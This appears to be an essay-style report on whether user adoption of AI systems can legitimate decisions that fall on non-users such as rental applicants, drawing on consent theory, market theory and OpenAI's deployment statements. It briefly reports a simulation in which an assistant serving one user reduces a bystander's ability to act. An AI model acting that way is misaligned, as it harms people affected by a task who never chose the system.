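# Whether user adoption can legitimate AI decisions that fall on non-users

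## What does it mean to say that adoption legitimates a decision?

AI systems make or guide many decisions about people: whom a landlord accepts as a tenant, whose job application reaches a recruiter, which posts a platform shows or removes. Often, the person affected by the decision did not choose the system, and someone else did. Legitimacy is the moral right to hold power over others, so it is a question of legitimacy whether that choice can give anyone a right to impose the system's decisions on people who had no part in it. Political philosophers have mostly asked this question about states. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that it applies equally to the firms and public bodies behind automated decision systems, since these systems affect people's money, work, healthcare and sometimes their liberty.

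Adoption, or uptake, means both the decision by people or organisations to use an AI system and the number who do. A *user* is a person who chooses a system for their own purposes. An *adopter* is an organisation, such as an agency, employer or landlord, that chooses a system to make or guide decisions about others. A *decision subject* is the person the system decides about, whether or not they use it. A *non-user* is a person who did not choose a system but is affected by its decision.

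This definition counts people as non-users if they did not choose the AI system, whether or not they have contact with it. A job applicant who types her details into an employer's screening software is a non-user because the employer chose the software. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, instead reserves "non-user" for people who do not operate an AI assistant directly but whom it reaches through stored information, microphones and cameras, or its own actions. The job applicant would fall outside that definition. She fits better under the label "participant" from *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which refers to someone who has to deal with AI because she is trying to do something else.

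### Where users and decision subjects come apart

In the simplest case, one person uses a tool that affects another. A driver relies on driver assistance and the car hits someone else's vehicle. Richards and colleagues count 41 Tesla crashes in one group of incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, and several involved emergency vehicles. An AI note-taker captures everyone in a meeting, and a wearable assistant processes the speech of bystanders. In Spain, people used an AI app to alter photographs of young girls so that they appeared naked, and the pictures circulated in the town of Almendralejo. The app did what its users wanted, whereas the car and the note-taker affect people the user may never have thought about. An argument that adoption legitimates a decision must not justify the altered photographs, however many people download the app. *Whose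 Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who uses an AI system privately is not a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, so European law would not necessarily treat the person who altered the photographs as a responsible operator.

A platform's decisions reach further, because its users' habits make its rankings matter to other people. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, according to the incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues describe. The outlets' editors may well use Google themselves, but the loss came from other people's use of it, and no editor could have prevented that loss by switching to a different search engine.

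Organisations also adopt systems to make decisions about other people. Workday sells personnel software to employers, not to the people applying for jobs with them. It must answer claims that the software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

Suppose a tenant applies for a flat, and a screening tool to which the landlord subscribes checks the records it holds under her name and rejects her. She never chose the tool and may not know it exists. The landlord is the adopter, the tenant is a decision subject and a non-user, and the vendor that built the tool has no dealings with her. She might want to show that the rejection was a mistake and have it reversed (*contestability*), or to know what she could change so that her next application succeeds (*recourse*).

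Real renters are often in a position like hers. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that landlords increasingly screen tenants with digital tools that may include algorithms and AI. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) asked renters which company had screened their application. Three per cent named a screening or reporting company, and 76 per cent mistakenly named their landlord or property manager. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* says that screening reports can contain another person's criminal record or out-of-date information, and that many landlords do not properly tell applicants of their legal right to dispute it. A guest commentary, CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), makes the same complaint from the perspective of rejected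 families, who can do little afterwards.

How often AI harms people other than its users is less clear than these cases suggest. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not directly and intentionally interacted with the system. Richards and colleagues examined 962 AI incidents of all kinds and found a more even split, with members of the public going about ordinary civic life harmed in 39 per cent of incidents and users in 35 per cent, including some incidents that harmed both. By contrast, an analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, found that the victim was the person using the system in the vast majority of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the difference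 to generative AI, where malicious use such as impersonation is common. That may be right, but press reports favour sensational stories, so a deepfake is more likely to be reported than a rejected rental application. The counts therefore establish that AI regularly harms non-users, but not what share of all harm falls on them.

### Legitimacy as a relation

Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between a decision-maker who holds power and a decision subject. They define power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests. Judging whether a screening tool is legitimate therefore requires specifying over whom. A valid contract between landlord and vendor does not establish whether either of them has rightful power over the tenant. A single system can also involve several such relations, since the vendor's engineers decide what counts as a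 warning sign in an applicant's file and the landlord decides how to respond.

Only some software creates a new relation that needs justifying. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers the law has already authorised, such as an employer's power to hire, need no further justification, and they accept that this may cover many firms that screen applicants. They are concerned with power that automation gives to somebody new or changes in kind. They cite COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use in pretrial detention decisions, which gave its maker, Northpointe, influence that had belonged to the state. As they read him, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is more sceptical and holds that AI used inside an already coercive institution needs no new legitimation.

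The tenant's case falls somewhere in between. A landlord who reads the screening report and makes up his own mind is using a power he already had, with more information. If he rejects everyone the tool flags, part of the decision has passed to a vendor that had no such power before. The vendor's part in the decision then needs a justification, and the obvious candidate is the landlord's decision to subscribe.

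Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape others' prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To judge whether power is justified, Lazar asks *what* ends it serves, *how* its holder uses it, and *who* holds it and by what right. The landlord wants a tenant who pays the rent and looks after the flat, which is a respectable end. The *how* question covers whether the records are really the applicant's, whether the tool treats similar applicants alike, and whether she can see the evidence and reply to it. The *who* question is why this landlord and this vendor get to judge her at all.

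Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the how question and calls the right to hold power "authority", whereas Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the answer to the who question. In this report, *normative legitimacy* follows Stone and Mittelstadt's usage and means the moral right of a decision-maker to hold power over the people it decides about.

Stone and Mittelstadt use an example about a friend's money to argue that the who question is separate. Even if you invest well, care about your friend and would manage her finances better than she does, you have no right to take them over. Some philosophers disagree with the general lesson. Richard Arneson, for instance, holds that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. The example counts against his view when the decision is about the friend's own life, but less clearly in the tenant's case,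 because the flat was never hers to allocate. The tenant can object that strangers have acquired a power to deny her housing, but a further argument is needed to show that good results would not answer that objection.

*Perceived legitimacy* is a separate concept, meaning people's belief that a decision-maker holds its power rightfully. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) treats it as a regulatory goal in itself, arguing that people cooperate with authority they recognise and resist authority they do not. Abiri's leading example is social media. Platforms gave vastly more people the means to speak and organise, but the public kept asking why a few firms should set the rules.

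Abiri defines perceived legitimacy by the beliefs of those subject to the power, so high uptake among users does not measure it. A landlord's decision to renew his subscription does not show what applicants think. Even a sincere and widespread belief can be wrong, as the public's good opinion of Enron and Volkswagen was before their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt urge particular caution about AI because the more deeply an institution enters daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider whether it should have the power it has. If so, adoption can itself produce the belief in legitimacy that it seems to be evidence of.

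### Three claims about adoption

When a firm answers a complaint by citing its millions of users, it could mean that people have consented to the system, that they have in effect voted for it, or that it must do good because so many people use it. These claims are often conflated, but each depends on different facts, especially facts about non-users.

The consent claim is that people who adopt a system agree to its decisions. Consent is voluntary, informed permission from the person whose rights or interests are at stake, and it makes acceptable what would otherwise be wrong. In Lazar's example, an owner lets someone take her car while she is abroad. Her permission makes this a loan rather than a violation of her property right, and she can give it because the car is hers. To extend the claim to non-users, a defender would have to show either that they gave permission by some act other than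 adoption or that the user had standing to give it for them. The landlord's subscription is not an act of the applicants, and it does not give the landlord standing to consent for them. If the renters in TechEquity's research are typical, most applicants could not have agreed to the vendor's role, because they did not know which company it was.

The problem grows when software acts on its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied. Those people rarely received notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done. The study concludes that consent from the person who delegated the task does not settle whether an act that changes someone else's situation is legitimate.

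The mandate claim is more ambitious because it does not need everyone's agreement. A citizen who loses a vote must normally put up with the result, so if adoption resembles a vote, a system with enough users could bind people who dislike it. The claim is modelled on *democratic authorisation*, which is permission to hold power that comes from a procedure in which the people governed have equal influence. A defender would therefore have to show that non-users had a vote that counted as much as a user's. In the market for screening software, a landlord with two hundred flats has much more influence than a landlord with one, and the tenant has none.

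Some other means of pressure might help the tenant. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, which is leaving a product, organisation or place out of dissatisfaction, from *voice*, which is trying to change a decision or rule by complaint, vote, appeal or argument. The landlord can cancel his subscription or complain to the vendor as a paying customer, but the tenant has no subscription to cancel.

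On the evidence claim, adoption is a sign that the system works and does not grant permission. Landlords who renew year after year presumably find that the tool spares them unpaid rent. To extend the claim to non-users, a defender would have to show that what benefits adopters also benefits other people, or at least does not harm them. Economists use the term externality, or *spillover*, for a benefit or harm that one person's choice brings to someone else. When the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the landlord loses almost nothing if the next applicant takes the flat, so her loss need not affect his decision to renew.

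The same gap can arise without any error or ill will. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in between 27 and 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on its objective, its capability and the layout. Grid worlds are very different from the rental market, so these percentages do not carry over, but an assistant there could also serve its user well, and so merit adoption, by taking options away from someone else.

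Suppose a defender could rule that out and show that screening tools leave tenants as a group better off, perhaps because landlords who trust the tool rent to people they would once have refused. That would answer Lazar's "what" question. It might even make using the tool permissible, all things considered, just as Stone and Mittelstadt think the apartheid government in South Africa could permissibly enforce the law against murder although it had no right to rule. To show that the good result also gives a right to decide, the defender would still need Arneson's premise that achieving the right ends is what confers that right.

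## What is the best case for treating adoption as a mandate?

Economists developed the fullest version of the mandate claim long before AI, to explain who controls a market economy. In *Human Action*, Ludwig von Mises compares entrepreneurs to helmsmen who steer production on the orders of a captain, the consumer. A firm that makes things people do not want loses money, and one that serves them better replaces it. Manufacturers put the same pressure on their suppliers, so buyers ultimately determine who owns the factories and what the workers earn. Mises concludes that owners are "mandataries" of the consumers, agents who act on their instructions, and that consumers can dismiss them in "an election daily repeated".

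Econlib's *Profits Are Social Authentication* credits the economist W. H. Hutt with popularising the term "consumers' sovereignty" in the 1930s. It gives the example of a new toaster. If the toaster makes a profit, people have cast more "votes" with their money for making it than for using the same resources on something else.

Mises thinks spending improves on voting because it also serves minorities. In an election only the votes for the winning side affect policy, whereas publishers print poetry for a few readers as well as detective stories for most, and bakers make special bread for people on diets. He admits that the rich have more votes than the poor, but answers that consumers made them rich by buying what they offered, and that they can stay rich only by continuing to give consumers what they want. That is harder to believe of someone who inherited a block of flats in a city short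 of housing. Mises makes an exception for monopoly prices, which he thinks infringe the consumers' control.

A company that sells tenant-screening software has this kind of mandate from landlords. Mises denies that a "chocolate king" rules his customers, because they can buy chocolate elsewhere, and landlords can drop a screening vendor just as easily. But the vendor has power over applicants, who are not its customers. Mises also describes consumers, when they act as buyers, as callous and without consideration for other people. If he is right, a vendor could obey its customers perfectly and have no reason to treat applicants well.

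A defender could reply that applicants are consumers too, since they pay for housing. A landlord whose tool rejects reliable tenants loses their rent to competitors with better tools. This is probably the best way to extend consumer sovereignty to people who did not choose the system, and it may work where landlords judge applicants independently. But an applicant's money counts as a vote only if a landlord accepts it. An applicant wrongly rejected by one landlord can rent from another, unless the second landlord relies on the same vendor or the same faulty records.

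### How buying differs from voting

The economist James Buchanan also favoured markets in many respects, but he thought the slogan "one dollar, one vote" hid important differences between markets and voting. In *Vote et marché* (1954), the French translation of his article on individual choice in voting and the market, he compares the two as ideal types from the chooser's point of view. The table lists his six differences, and its last column applies them to a landlord who subscribes to a screening tool.

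| | Buyer | Voter | Landlord choosing a screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Gets what they choose | Cannot know which option will win | Gets the tool he chooses |
| Sense of taking part | Treats prices and options as given | Knows that they are helping to decide for a group | Thinks as a buyer, while deciding for others |
| Responsibility | Bears the cost of their own choice | Shares responsibility and can abstain | Bears the fee and any lost rent, but not the applicant's loss |
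| Options | Can divide spending among many things | Usually faces all-or-nothing choices | Can choose among tools, while the applicant gets a yes or a no |
| Coercion | Never ends up in an outvoted minority | May have to accept a result they opposed | Is never outvoted, while applicants accept a result on which they had no vote |
| Power | Depends on income | Ideally equal | Depends on how many flats he owns, and applicants have none |

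Buchanan concludes that markets are better than voting for individual freedom and rational choice, because buyers know what they will get and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. He allows that voting may do more to make people consider the general interest. His comparison gives a better argument for adoption than the captain and the helmsman do. A vote binds the people who lose it, whereas a purchase seems to bind nobody. If most people dislike a chatbot, they can ignore it while the rest keep using it.

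That advantage depends on people choosing for themselves, which Buchanan identifies at the outset as a feature of markets. Voters, by contrast, choose for a whole group. The landlord also chooses for other people, but they can neither decline the product, as a shopper could, nor vote on the decision, as a citizen could.

Buchanan also gives a reason to doubt that adoption shows what even users think the rules should be. He suggests that people tend to follow their tastes when they buy and their values when they vote. A man may vote for prohibition and visit his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent, and a businessman who puts up a billboard may vote to ban billboards. Similarly, a landlord might subscribe to a screening tool because his competitors have one and still support a law restricting such tools for every landlord. When he subscribes, he is making a choice about his own flats, given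 what everyone else is doing, rather than about how the whole market should work.

Someone in the market tradition could answer that the rejected applicant has not been coerced. Buchanan defines freedom narrowly, as the absence of coercion, and treats unequal incomes as a difference in power rather than freedom. His former colleague DBx (2017) adds in *Quotation of the Day* that the collective decisions Buchanan had in mind were those the state makes and enforces. On this view, a private landlord who says no leaves the applicant in the same position as before. This is a serious reply, but it abandons the claim that adoption is a mandate. If the landlord needs no authority over applicants to refuse them, it does not matter how many landlords have adopted the tool.

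### "Our use is our consent"

A more popular argument doesn't rely on economics. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and some people infer from numbers like this that the public has agreed to what AI companies are doing. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel describes this argument in *Objection 1* (2024) in order to reject it.

The argument from adoption is stronger than the familiar claim that people consent by clicking "I agree" on terms they haven't read. People who open a chatbot every day know from experience what it does for them and can stop at any time, so their continued use is a better sign of willingness than a single click. It may also be a better guide to what people want than asking them in advance, because people find it hard to judge an invention they have never seen. Samuel quotes the remark, dubiously attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have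 asked for faster horses.

She answers first that consent has to be informed, and much of the public does not know the downsides of these systems. She mentions that generative AI uses so much energy that Google and Microsoft were retreating from their climate pledges. She also argues that people often use technology under pressure. She says she would not be on X if journalists did not consider it important for their work, and she cites a survey in which many young people wished social media had never been invented but felt they had to use it.

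Neither users' ignorance nor the pressure on them completely defeats the argument. We do not usually consider a buyer's consent void because she did not know how much electricity the factory used. Most people take jobs because they need the money, and we still hold them to their contracts. Ignorance and pressure come in degrees, and a defender could say that the ordinary chatbot user has enough knowledge and freedom to consent to using it.

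Samuel's third answer is harder to rebut because it concerns what the user has agreed to. Someone who uses an AI system to write a grocery list has not agreed to the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at general reasoning. Samuel says polls find that most Americans do not want AGI, although plenty of them want AI built for particular tasks. The same point applies to less dramatic projects. A user's permission covers only what she had reason to think she was permitting, not whatever the company does with the revenue.

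To extend this argument to non-users, a defender must show that one person's permission can count as another's. Lazar doubts that it can even in ordinary cases, such as when someone shares data that lets a platform draw conclusions about people who never shared theirs. Samuel appeals to a Roman proverb that what touches all should be decided by all. She does not think the public should settle technical details, and she quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, who would ask voters about the goals of policy and leave the means to others.

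### The right not to be outvoted

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley asks the reverse question, whether people who dislike AI may stop others from using it. He distinguishes pluralist from "homogenizing" democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different values some control over how they are governed without letting any group impose its way of life on the rest. Homogenizing democracy looks for the values of the good majority and makes everyone live by them.

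Masley asks the reader to imagine a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town puts every building to a vote, the mosque will probably never go up, because most residents believe that it teaches a false religion. He then imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter do not care about. He thinks banning the product on those numbers would be obviously wrong, and he objects when opponents of data centres say that no one is asking for them. By his account, about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, and their demand helps pay for the buildings.

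This is a good argument against the common complaint that an AI system is illegitimate because most people would prefer that it did not exist. Critics who treat users as dupes or outsiders leave out people whose interests also count. But the argument protects a freedom to use something, not a mandate to decide about other people. The mosque does not decide where the Catholics may live, and if its members ran a service that scored every tenant in town, the Catholics could object on pluralist grounds, since one group would be imposing its judgement on another.

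Masley anticipates the objection that AI use harms third parties, but he mainly discusses harm from data centres. He thinks data centres impose no more on their neighbours than other normal industries do, and that most alarming stories about dry taps and evacuated towns prove unfounded when checked. Even if he is right about water and noise, that doesn't settle how the software affects people once it runs.

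He also thinks some matters should not be left to private choice. In his view, people have a democratic right to a say over technology that could create dangerous weapons, concentrate wealth and power in a few laboratories or escape human control, just as they have a say over whether a neighbour may own a nuclear bomb. He has no interest in consulting the Taliban about how today's chatbots behave, because they can use another product, but says he would revisit the question if AI came to run all of society. So his case for leaving AI to its users holds only while other people can largely avoid its decisions, and a rejected applicant has already been unable to avoid one, though on a much smaller scale than AI running all of society.

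### What OpenAI has claimed

Companies have made similar claims, usually with more qualifications than their critics acknowledge. In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had chosen ChatGPT's moral framework. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman said that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and written a "model spec", a document of rules for the model's behaviour. He said he was the person to hold accountable, since he or the board could overrule a decision. Fortune also reported that he and the board had the final say.

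Altman then said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", and that his job was to reflect people's preferences, "for now, of our user base and eventually of humanity". This goes beyond Mises's consumer sovereignty, in which consumers decide which products survive, because Altman's users would also supply the values by which the product operates.

Most of the difficulty lies in the period that "for now" describes. Until everyone is a user, users' views have to stand in for humanity's, and Altman did not say what the weights would be. If they followed usage, the heaviest users would count most and non-users would not count at all. There is still a practical case for starting with users, because a company hears from them constantly. Altman said they had sometimes persuaded OpenAI that it was blocking something it should allow. But if a user harms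 someone with the system, that person may have no way to reach the company, or may not know which system the user had used.

Carlson asked whether an average of humanity's views would turn ChatGPT against gay marriage. Altman answered that users should be able to hold their own views without the AI telling them they are immoral. In effect, he moved from averaging people's values to letting each person keep their own. That is a sensible way to handle disagreement when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but it does not help when a user's wishes conflict with someone else's, as when a user wants an altered photograph of a classmate. Altman accepted such limits, at least in the extreme case, when he said it was not in society's interest for ChatGPT to help people make bioweapons, even if the user was a curious biologist.

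Masley would reject the average. He thinks a chatbot with the median American's views would be unsure about evolution and much more conservative than the people calling for democratic AI expect. He would rather different communities build their own models. Neither he nor Altman explains how to choose between two communities' values when a single decision affects both.

OpenAI's more considered argument is about how to release AI rather than whose morals it should have. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release increasingly capable systems and learn from each. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that gradual release lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, gives governments time to regulate, and lets society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". Society would agree on very wide limits to the use of AI, and individual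 users would have a lot of discretion within those limits. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this approach with the company's earlier caution over GPT‑2, a language model it at first held back for fear of misuse. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman calls the policy one of the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard.

On this account, adoption gives society the experience it needs to make a decision later, without assuming that users have already made it. This is more plausible than treating each user as a voter, and OpenAI does not claim that use is enough. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that, besides giving everyone access to AI, the world needs to make key decisions about it through democratic processes, so that AI laboratories are not the only ones making them.

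The plan can serve non-users only if the lessons from each release include how it affected them. Regulators, courts and journalists will provide some of that information, but the quickest feedback comes from customers, and a landlord who screens tenants with AI is unlikely to report that it rejected a good tenant, because he never met that person. The plan also depends on the stakes being low. They may be low for someone trying out a chatbot but high for a job applicant when an employer uses it to rank applications.

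Companies can reply that they at least publish the principles their models follow, so anyone can criticise them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) responds that transparency is different from democratic authorisation, because no democratic body had the authority to settle what is in the document, however thoughtful it is. The paper is criticising Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the point would apply equally to OpenAI's model spec. Publication lets outsiders see a decision and object to it, but the company still decides whether the objection changes anything.

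### Power the adopter already had

The best defence of many everyday systems rests on the adopter's existing power to decide, not on the systems' popularity. Lenders could turn down borrowers, and landlords could turn down tenants, long before they had software to help them. They have changed their methods many times, from personal references to credit scores, and nobody thinks a bank needs new permission from the public each time it buys new software. If that power is already legitimate, the new tool is just another way of using it.

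Himmelreich's scepticism about any new need for legitimation supports the same conclusion. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that the amount of coercion is the wrong measure. A new relation of power can arise when a new party gains influence over the decision subject or when an existing decision-maker gains a different kind of power.

COMPAS involves both changes. It gave its maker influence over pretrial detention, and it gave judges a more complex and opaque way of deciding. Stone and Mittelstadt also discuss the British government's trial of GOV.UK Chat, a ChatGPT-powered assistant for people with questions about public services. The government has the authority to answer such questions, but Stone and Mittelstadt worry that the trial also gave OpenAI unauthorised control over people's dealings with the state.

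This test could apply too widely. Banks take advice from consultants and landlords use letting agents, and it would be strange if every outside expert needed a separate mandate. Stone and Mittelstadt limit the problem to third parties who make substantive decisions about policy and to processes that change substantially, which excludes the spreadsheet. A vendor that retrieves court records on request has probably not acquired any power that needs justifying, whereas one that decides how many years an eviction should count against someone probably has. Many real products do some of both, so plenty of cases will still be hard to place.

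When the inherited-power argument succeeds, it does not depend on adoption. A landlord has the same right to choose his tenant whether he is the vendor's first customer or its ten-thousandth. Wide adoption can even weaken the argument. Each landlord has a right to refuse to let his own flats, but none has a right to keep someone out of every flat in the city. If they all follow one vendor's recommendations, the vendor comes close to having that power, which it cannot have inherited from any of them.

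### Where uptake has given private rules force

Market-driven certification is the nearest precedent for adoption that creates authority. Its rules are private, but they gained force because enough buyers chose products made under them. The Forest Stewardship Council and similar bodies write forestry standards, and timber companies accept inspections to carry the label, even though governments generally don't force them to join. In a 2002 study of these schemes, Benjamin Cashore traces their authority to the supply chain, where producers follow the rules because retailers ask for labelled wood.

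The forestry comparison helps a screening vendor less than it seems to. Companies sign up to the forestry rules they have to obey, even if large retailers leave them little choice, while applicants do not sign up to a screening tool. The Forest Stewardship Council also gives environmental and social groups votes alongside business, so its claim to speak for people who live near a forest rests on its procedures as well as its sales.

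Technology firms have used adoption more directly for political ends. Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call it "regulatory entrepreneurship" when a company's business plan depends on changing the law. Such companies may enlist their customers to help. Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen trace much of the political power of large platforms to consumers who value the service and resist attempts to restrict it. Customers are entitled to lobby for a service they like, and politicians should listen to them. But the support of a large customer base explains why a law is hard to pass without showing that the company should have the power the law would limit.

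### Use, approval and habit

Even if adoption does not give a company the right to decide, it might still be a sign that the public accepts the company's power. But the survey results that Masley reports show why the number of users does not measure approval. People are more likely to say that AI helps than that it hurts with most of the things they use it for, but Americans also think it is more likely to make society worse than better. Those answers could come from two groups, satisfied users and hostile non-users, or from the same people, who like what a chatbot does for them but fear what everyone else will do with it.

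Liking a chatbot doesn't show what someone thinks of an algorithm that decides her benefit claim. Waldman and Martin (2022), whom Stone and Mittelstadt quote, ask when, if ever, people see the use of algorithms in public policy decisions as legitimate. To find out, researchers have to ask people directly about particular kinds of decision, because people's views can't be inferred from the number of agencies that have bought a system.

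Stone and Mittelstadt see some value in public acceptance because the fear of losing it can make decision-makers behave better. Campaigns over sweatshop labour, for example, put pressure on Nike and Apple. Adoption can have this effect only if people keep judging the institution as they use it.

However, daily use can weaken that judgement, an effect Stone and Mittelstadt call embeddedness. An automated system may benefit from this effect twice if it runs on a platform people already depend on daily. Stone and Mittelstadt add that algorithms look objective, that large datasets can make a decision seem more legitimate than it is, and that trade secrecy keeps the public from checking.

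How strong these effects are for AI is uncertain, and they probably differ between the people who use a tool and the people it is used on. A landlord who consults a screening tool every week has many chances to get used to it, while an applicant may encounter it only once, when it rejects her. But if habit does dull people's judgement, that is a problem for gradual release. OpenAI's plan relies on people learning what they want from AI through everyday use, which could also make them less inclined to ask what they want.

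## Can one person's consent bind another?

In 1976, the philosopher A. John Simmons defined consent as giving someone a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act (*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*). Under this definition, you can let a guest sleep in your own bedroom but not in your flatmate's, because only your flatmate is normally free to decide who sleeps there.

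Robert Nozick takes a similar view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a state that does little more than protect people's rights. He thinks each person has a moral boundary, and that their consent lets others cross it but doesn't let anyone cross another person's boundary. People may consent to anything being done to them, unless they have an obligation to a third party not to allow it.

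One person can sometimes consent for another. Someone with power of attorney can sign a contract for the person who appointed him because that person agreed to this earlier, and a parent can agree to a child's operation because the child is unable to decide. *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich 2014) begins from John Locke's distinction between parental authority and political authority, which adults have to agree to. A landlord who subscribes to a screening tool is neither the parent nor the appointed agent of the people who apply for his flat, so he can waive only his own claims, such as a claim against the vendor if the tool turns away someone who would have paid the rent.

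### What valid consent requires

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022) lists criteria for valid consent. The person giving consent must communicate it, act without coercion, have true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to, and be mentally fit and paying attention. The party receiving consent must not mislead her or have her under its power. Lazar adds that the person who gave consent can take it back, and that consent should be public enough for other people to check. For example, a neighbour who sees a stranger starting your car has reason to stop him, unless the stranger can show that you agreed, perhaps by holding up your keys.

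Consent is also limited in scope, as Samuel argued about chatbot users and AGI. Singh imagines a software agent that is about to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's instruction covers her own appearance in the picture, but the agent also needs her friends' permission.

A landlord could ask applicants to permit a screening report through a clause in the application form. Their consent would be a better basis for the report than his subscription, because it would come from the people whose records the vendor searches. Stone and Mittelstadt explain why it would still often fail.

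Their first objection is that applicants know too little to consent. People cannot consent to a system they have never heard of, and they often cannot tell when or how an organisation is using one. Even an applicant who has been told about the tool might also need to know what data it was trained on, how the landlord uses its output and what this means for her chances. Some models have millions of interdependent features, and Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will never understand such models well enough to give meaningful consent.

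That last point may set too high a standard for consent. Patients agree to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, provided they know the risks and alternatives. An applicant could similarly give informed consent without understanding the model if the form stated which records the vendor would search, how often it confuses one person with another, and what would happen if it flagged her. A line about a "background check" includes none of this information.

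The second objection, that applicants have little choice, is harder to fix with a better form. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways in which people can lack a reasonable alternative to an automated system:

- There may be only one provider. A defendant cannot take his case to a different criminal justice system because he dislikes its risk scores.
- Every provider in a sector may use such systems, so that changing provider means facing another one.
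- An alternative may exist but be impractical, such as a public school that admits pupils without an algorithm but is too far away.

People with little money or social standing have fewer alternatives, so they are more likely to face these systems involuntarily. An applicant with savings can stay in a hotel while she looks for a landlord who reads applications himself, but one whose lease ends on Friday will sign the consent clause. If legitimacy depends on consent, the people who are already worst off will most often be subject to illegitimate systems. Consent may still be the right standard, since it may correctly identify who has a complaint. But a signed form is weaker evidence of willingness when the signer has more to lose by refusing.

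Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems, where going without the service is a reasonable option. For example, a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can buy shoes without using it.

### Effects on people who did not agree

In *Lecture II* (2024), Lazar argues that one person's consent does little to justify harm to those who did not consent. He accepts that people who join a social media platform agree to its terms and can be expected to know the rules, and that joining gives the platform some authority over them if the rules are reasonable. But misinformation, harassment and manipulation on the platform also harm people who never joined.

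Lazar describes a man trapped in a tank who will drown if it holds more than 700 litres of water. A thousand people each have a button that pours in one litre and earns them a reward. If they all press, the man drowns, although no single press made the difference. Lazar uses the example to argue that platforms should take responsibility for harms to which each user contributes very little. It also shows why the number of people who consent doesn't legitimate the harm, since the man would have the same complaint even if all thousand had read and accepted the scheme's terms.

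Data about one person can affect another. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a shop that predicts Alice's pregnancy using a model built from other people's data. The others may all have agreed to tracking, but the shop has still learned something about Alice. According to *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (2020), consent to the use of personal data protects people's autonomy, because others can use such data to predict or control what they do. Alice has the same interest in autonomy, even though the model was built from other people's data.

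Effects on non-users also weaken the consent of people who do agree. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar considers someone who expects to suffer an arrangement's effects whatever she does, because enough other people will accept it. If she accepts too, this shows only that she would rather bear those effects with the small benefit of agreeing than without it.

One person's data can reveal something about other buyers, so perhaps a seller could ask each of them for permission before using that information to set her price. The economic model in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) suggests that this can work well. Total welfare in the model is at least as high when each buyer can refuse as when sellers use the data freely or the law bans its use. In one example, using the data to set one buyer's price lowers welfare by 50/320, and using it to set another's raises welfare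 by 161/320. Free use produces a gain of 111/320, a ban produces none, and a right to refuse produces a gain of 161/320.

Buyers in the model decide using public information, so a refusal reveals nothing new about them. Applicants for a flat are worse off, because a landlord may treat a refusal to be screened as a warning sign. The model still shows that there are options besides letting adopters do as they like or banning the technology.

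### Silence and imagined agreement

Non-users who have not agreed openly may have agreed tacitly, by living in a society where such systems are common and not objecting. Locke needed this kind of argument because, as teaching notes from Pomona College explain, he held that a state has authority only over people who consent to it, and most people never expressly do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), he thought that merely being in a country was a sign of submitting to its government. Singh reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent an empty idea, because people who do not consent are governed just like those who do.

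David Hume made the best-known objection. He imagined a man who is carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. Staying on board shows that the man prefers the ship to drowning, but not that he accepts the captain's authority. Similarly, a tenant who keeps applying for flats shows only that she wants somewhere to live.

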